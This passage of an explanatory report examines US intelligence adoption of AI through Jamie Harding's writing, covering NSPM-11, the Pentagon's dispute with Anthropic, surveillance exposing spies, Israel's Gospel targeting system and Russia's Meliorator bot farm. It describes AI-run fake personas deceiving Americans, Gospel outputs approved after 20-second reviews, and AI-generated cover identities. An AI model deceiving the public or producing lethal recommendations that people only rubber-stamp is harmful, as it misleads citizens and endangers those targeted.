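Government policy has since moved towards the speed Harding wanted. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the memorandum's promises on civil liberties as lip service. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* is more favourable and sees both speed and safeguards as necessary.

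The agencies are already well past low-side trials. By May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems. An official quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* said the Pentagon had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. That is much less than the 18 months for approving a new cloud service, although updating an existing supplier's product is easier.

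In the April speech in which he announced the CIA's AI "coworkers", deputy director Michael Ellis said the agency could not let "the whims of a single company" limit its use of AI, Defense One reported. He did not name a company, but the Pentagon was then in a dispute with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

Anthropic had asked that its models not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, for which it considered current models too unreliable. The Pentagon wanted to use them for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Scoop*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that Raytheon doesn't dictate how the military uses its missiles. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply-chain risk.

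Anthropic sued, with mixed results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). In August a federal judge in California struck down one of the two designations and Hegseth's order that other contractors stop doing business with the company. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation, so the Pentagon could keep removing Anthropic's products from its own systems.

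The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, nevertheless used Anthropic's Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. Officials told The New York Times that this use was "experimental". The NSA was testing the military's own defences and looking for weaknesses in the networks of countries such as China and Russia. One former official said giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament". The exception resembles Harding's third step, in which mission needs can outweigh a security objection. But she requires a named senior official to accept the risk, and neither Axios nor the Times identifies one.

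Harding does not appear to have commented publicly on the CIA's AI coworkers, the NSA's use of Mythos or the dispute with Anthropic, though the dispute is relevant to her forecast about targeting. The Pentagon's Maven system already analyses intelligence and suggests targets for airstrikes, and officials say it no longer uses Anthropic's tools. Under NSPM-11, agency heads must end agreements with companies whose "pattern of conduct" conflicts with administration policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). Suppliers will therefore find it harder to insist on their own limits, and the limits that apply will depend more on the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, which the law firm expected the Pentagon to revise soon.

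## AI in the contest with China and Russia

Harding wants faster adoption of AI largely because she thinks China and Russia will exploit any delay. In April 2023, CSIS published *Seven Critical Technologies for Winning the Next War*, a paper she wrote with the researcher Harshana Ghoorhoo on the technologies that could decide a contest with those countries.

### Seven technologies and two kinds of conflict

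Harding and Ghoorhoo expected a future war to be either a "slow smolder" or a "hot blast". In a slow smolder, a state wins without firing a shot. China might support Taiwanese politicians who favour unification, weaken the island's democratic institutions and convince its leaders that the United States would stay out of a fight, until Taiwan accepted Beijing's terms. In a hot blast, China would attack with precision weapons, cut communications and try to eliminate Taiwan's leadership before any ally could arrive.

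AI has a role in both a smolder and a hot blast. A smolder consists of small moves that each look harmless, so software would have to pick faint signs out of a lot of noise. Detecting preparations for a hot blast early could give leaders a few crucial hours.

To decide which technologies mattered most, the two researchers studied earlier lists and interviewed people from government, industry and venture capital. They found broad agreement on 30 or more technologies, so they asked participants to spend an imaginary billion dollars on a single project. They also applied three tests: how much a technology would matter to national security within ten years, whether it needed government support to reach the market, and whether the agencies could absorb it.

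The final list has seven technologies. The government should "sprint" on bioengineering, quantum technology and secure communications networks, funding them as if the country were already at war. It should "follow" on space-based sensors, batteries, robotics and AI, letting companies lead while it signals what it wants to buy and adapts commercial products.

AI was among the "follow" technologies, although it won more of the billion-dollar votes than anything else. A technology qualified for a sprint if the need was urgent, if research would take a long time, or if being first would bring a large advantage and the United States was in danger of falling behind. A "follow" label therefore didn't mean that a technology was less important. Companies were already investing heavily in AI, so public money would have made less difference there.

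Some of the experts had a stake in the answer, including executives from the defence companies Anduril, Lockheed Martin and Raytheon. The director of government affairs at PsiQuantum, a quantum computing company, also reviewed a draft. Quantum technology may well deserve a sprint, but the report gives no scores that would let a reader check this.

### AI as a "follow" technology in 2026

Intelligence agencies still buy the most capable AI models from the companies that build them. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) describes how agencies are changing the way they buy and deploy AI to keep up.

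The argument for urgency has grown stronger, though. Harding wrote in CSIS's *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?* in March 2026 that whoever wins the race to AI-enabled cyber offence "gains a significant, if temporary, advantage". This is close to one of her reasons for a sprint. She still rated the prize for quantum computing higher, because it would make a decade of stolen encrypted data readable. A temporary advantage goes to whoever adopts each new model fastest, and a government can do that without building models itself.

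A different weakness of following is that the supplier keeps some control. After SpaceX limited Ukraine's military use of its Starlink satellite network, Harding and Ghoorhoo warned in the 2023 report that dependence on one company can place national security "at the whim of that company's leadership". They did not extend this warning to AI, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic later raised the same problem.

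Companies were never suited to lead some of the work. The report recommended that the agencies plan how to test all seven technologies, perhaps most urgently those that use AI. It also recommended adding AI to Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the standards for analysis. A software company can't decide how much checking an analyst must do before passing a machine's summary to the president. "Follow" therefore still fits building general models, but testing them for intelligence work now meets Harding's standard for a sprint.

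### How cameras and records expose a spy

In her 2025 CSIS chapter, Harding argues that AI makes spying harder as well as easier. The software that helps an analyst find secrets in open data also helps a rival find the officers who collect them. Officials call this problem ubiquitous technical surveillance, which the Justice Department's inspector general defines as gathering and analysing data on a large scale to link people to places, events or things (DOJ OIG, 2025).

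Her first example is from Dubai in 2010, where a team from Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, assassinated a senior member of Hamas. The Emirati services compared camera footage with travel and phone records and identified the team within a month.

AI can now do much of that comparison. Suppose a security service has one picture of a suspected foreign officer meeting a local official:

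1. Facial recognition software turns the officer's face into a set of measurements and searches stored footage for close matches. Harding imagines a search covering ten years and many countries, since Chinese companies sell security cameras around the world.
2. Border records show which names the person has travelled under. A biometric passport ties a face or fingerprints to a name, so the same face under two names breaks the cover.
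3. Phone and travel records fill the gaps between cameras, as they did in Dubai.
4. Investigators test the cover story. An invented person may have no social media history, and a border guard can ask about the route to a childhood school and check the answer on Google Maps.
5. The service looks for everyone the officer has met, because any of them could be a source.

The last step is the most dangerous because a source usually lives in the country that is looking for spies, while an officer can often go home.

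Harding quotes a senior CIA technology officer who said in 2018 that surveillance in many places was already good enough for local services to locate the agency's officers without following them. She adds that China's Ministry of State Security has developed an AI system that can track US spies. She doesn't explain how it works or how often it makes mistakes.

If facial recognition software wrongly matched one face in 100,000, a search of 50 million people would flag 500 innocent people. In CSIS's *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield*, Harding and her colleague Aosheng Pusztaszeri report that Israeli facial recognition in Gaza struggled with grainy footage and sometimes wrongly linked people to Hamas. Travel and phone records would help a security service discard false matches, so cameras combined with these records threaten a spy more than cameras alone.

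The FBI's experience supports her view of the danger. DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025) examined how the bureau was coping with this kind of surveillance. According to HSToday's *Sinaloa Hack of FBI Phone Part of 'Existential' Tech Surveillance Threat* (2025), the inspector general found that it had affected FBI operations and threatened the safety of sources. Criminals as well as foreign states were using it.

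AI can also help officers hide. Harding and Ghoorhoo suggested in 2023 that it could plan routes around cameras and generate a cover identity with photos, videos and call histories. But the invented identity won't appear in records that other people made years ago, such as a school's class photos.

Harding concludes that intelligence services must either take more extreme precautions or accept that hiding is difficult and learn to "fight in the light". She wants them to use open sources first, share more with allies and the public, and save human spying for secrets worth the risk, such as how a foreign leader makes decisions. The 2023 report also predicted more brief, one-off deals with sources, which would leave less for cameras to record.

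### Lessons from Ukraine and 7 October

Harding calls the war in Ukraine the first truly open-source war. The Ukrainian government adapted a social services app so that people could report Russian positions, and by one estimate 260,000 did so in the first month of the 2022 invasion. Maxar supplied satellite images on demand. The images had no secret source to protect, so Ukraine and its allies could share them without declassifying them first.

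But open data exposes the people who produce it. Harding cites reports that a Russian submarine commander died in an attack after logging his runs on the fitness app Strava. Ukrainian soldiers carry phones too, so Russia can use the same methods against them.

Harding drew a different lesson from Hamas's attack on Israel. Besides the stolen attack plan and the young analyst's report, Israel had four warnings from its red team, a unit whose job is to challenge accepted views. Egypt also told Israel that "something big" was coming. The night before the attack, the security services saw dozens of Israeli SIM cards become active.

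Harding blames anchoring, the tendency to hold on to an early belief, and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new facts as support for it. She contrasts this with Israel's campaign against Hezbollah in Lebanon, where Israel took the threat seriously and had spent nearly 20 years preparing to strike. Hindsight probably makes the contrast look sharper, because the true warnings are easy to pick out once everyone knows what happened.

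AI could strengthen confirmation bias instead of correcting it. An analyst who believes that an enemy wants calm may ask an AI system for signs of calm and find them. An agency could tell the system to argue the opposite case, but Israel already had a red team to do that. The exercise would help only if senior officials had to answer the system's objections.

During the war that followed, some Israeli analysts trusted machines too much. Harding and Pusztaszeri describe Gospel, a system that could suggest more than 100 targets a day. Officers had previously identified about 50 a year by hand. Commanders pressed for more targets, and human review did little good when analysts had no time to disagree with the system. One analyst admitted to spending 20 seconds on each target and contributing nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

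### Influence operations

With enough data, people can find support for almost any story. Harding's example is that shark attacks and ice cream sales rise together because both increase in beach weather. A careless analyst might conclude that sharks prefer people who taste of ice cream. A propagandist could choose a misleading pattern like this on purpose.

Governments can sometimes weaken a false story by releasing intelligence before the story spreads, which Harding calls "pre-bunking". The Biden administration did this in early 2022 when it published evidence that Russia was about to invade Ukraine. The warning didn't stop the invasion, but she thinks it discredited Russia's excuses in advance and helped rally allies. The method depends on the intelligence being right, because a false alarm would make the next warning harder to believe.

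Her fullest account of AI propaganda is CSIS's *A Russian Bot Farm Used AI to Lie to Americans. What Now?*, from July 2024. An editor at RT, a Kremlin-linked news outlet, worked with Russia's security service to build a network of automated accounts. Software called Meliorator created personas for the accounts, posted in their names and amplified messages from other bots. The network included more than 1,000 fake American profiles and operated for two years before the United States, Canada and the Netherlands disrupted it.

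Propagandists once had to write many versions of a message by hand to find one that made people angry. Harding explained that AI can write the message, alter it for different audiences and distribute it within moments of an event. She had led the Senate inquiry into Russia's 2016 interference, and she considered US defences "anemic". She predicted that in another two years a bot would be able to learn which messages worked best on a very small group and feed that group more of them.

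That date has passed. Today's language models can tailor a message to a small group, but her article contains no evidence of how many people the Russian bots persuaded. She wanted social media companies to use AI to flag suspicious accounts and human teams to investigate them, and she wanted governments to teach people to read posts more sceptically.

Harding has written little about deepfakes, which are realistic AI-generated images, video or audio. The 2023 report lists them among the dangers of AI, and her chapter with Pusztaszeri mentions a fake video of Ukraine's president surrendering, which Russia released in March 2022. Her bot farm article discusses the 2024 US election but not deepfakes. She doesn't appear to have published a detailed view of how deepfakes affect elections.

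CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* cites a count of only 215 cases of deepfake election disinformation across 50 countries in 2024. It concludes that the feared "deepfake election" never came, though fakes and other manipulated media continued to erode trust. The count excludes undetected cases and text bots like Russia's. The think tank CEPA is more alarmed, arguing that AI has greatly increased the scale and sophistication of Russian and Chinese disinformation. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because a campaign can grow without changing many votes. Defense One noted that the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment left out disinformation.

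With China, Harding is more concerned about influence built slowly through local media, health aid and investment. After a year-long discussion series, she reported 58 specialists' ideas in CSIS's *How Open-Source, Real-Time Data Can Defeat China at the Edge*. They proposed collecting real-time data on local opinion, testing which messages work and adjusting them quickly. They also wanted the United States to invest in local newspapers and publicise true stories of failed Chinese promises.

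The article describes no trial of this approach. Vannevar Labs, a defence technology company, supported the project. Like the work of the Russian bots Harding feared, the approach involves finding the message that best suits a small audience. The specialists would rely on true stories and real local voices, but if Washington hid its funding of a newspaper, readers would have good reason to doubt that the voice was local.

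### Whether the United States is falling behind

Harding wrote in 2024 that the United States was "crawling" against disinformation while its adversaries had "strapped on a jet pack". The evidence that the United States is also behind in using data for intelligence is less clear.

Ruiz (2026), in *Machine Overmatch*, argues that China increasingly gathers data in bulk to map whole networks of people and organisations. Ruiz, a civilian in the US Department of the Air Force writing in a personal capacity, cites Salt Typhoon, a hacking group allegedly aligned with China that broke into US telecoms networks. Chinese law requires companies and citizens to support intelligence work. US agencies face tighter legal limits and often keep their data in separate systems.

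But Ruiz also finds that China has trouble combining different kinds of data and running advanced AI fast enough to use that data. Modelling a rival's society in real time is still an aspiration. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, likewise identify integration as the key to the Chinese military's AI goals.

China is trying to close any gap. CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026) describes a rapid push to bring AI into the armed forces. CSET has also studied thousands of the Chinese military's requests to suppliers from 2023 and 2024, which show what the military wants but not necessarily what it can use. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, considers China's advanced AI a serious and growing threat to US security. The Washington Times (2026) reports from the same study that at least seven Chinese developers make powerful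 models that anyone can download. Even with a good model, an agency still has to connect its databases.

China therefore seems to have an advantage in obtaining data, but the public evidence doesn't show that it uses the data better. Harding's 2023 report quotes her colleague James Lewis as saying that Russia and China worry about a US edge in several technologies, including robots linked to AI.

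The answer matters because people who think they are losing a race tend to hurry. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence* page describes a "race for AI dominance" that will determine who shapes the global order. If both sides believe they are behind, each has a reason to reduce testing, and each reduction puts more pressure on the other. Harding and Pusztaszeri acknowledge part of this danger when they warn that a race to out-innovate an enemy can crowd out ethics and rigorous testing.

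In 2023 Harding and Ghoorhoo argued that deterrence requires a credible ability to fight, and that the real risk was doing nothing. They were answering critics who feared that preparing for war would provoke one. Their argument does not address the risk of fielding systems too quickly, since a system that fails in a crisis would make the United States less able to fight.

In her written testimony to Congress in January 2026, *Defense through Offense*, Harding (2026) argued that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea see no clear line between war and peace. The testimony doesn't mention AI, but it shows how far she would go to act faster in the related field of cyber operations. She wanted the default answer to a proposed operation to be "yes", with objectors having to prove that it was too risky. She had proposed the same reversal for companies seeking access to the agencies' AI sandbox, and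 it would have the same weakness in cyber operations that use AI.

Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, also warned on 5 December 2026 of "potentially catastrophic risks" from AI and a coming period of cyber disruption, according to Associated Press' *British spy chief warns of AI's 'catastrophic risks' and cyber disruption ahead* (2026). Such disruption would be a reason to deploy defensive AI quickly, but also to test it first, because attackers would look for weaknesses in the new tools too.
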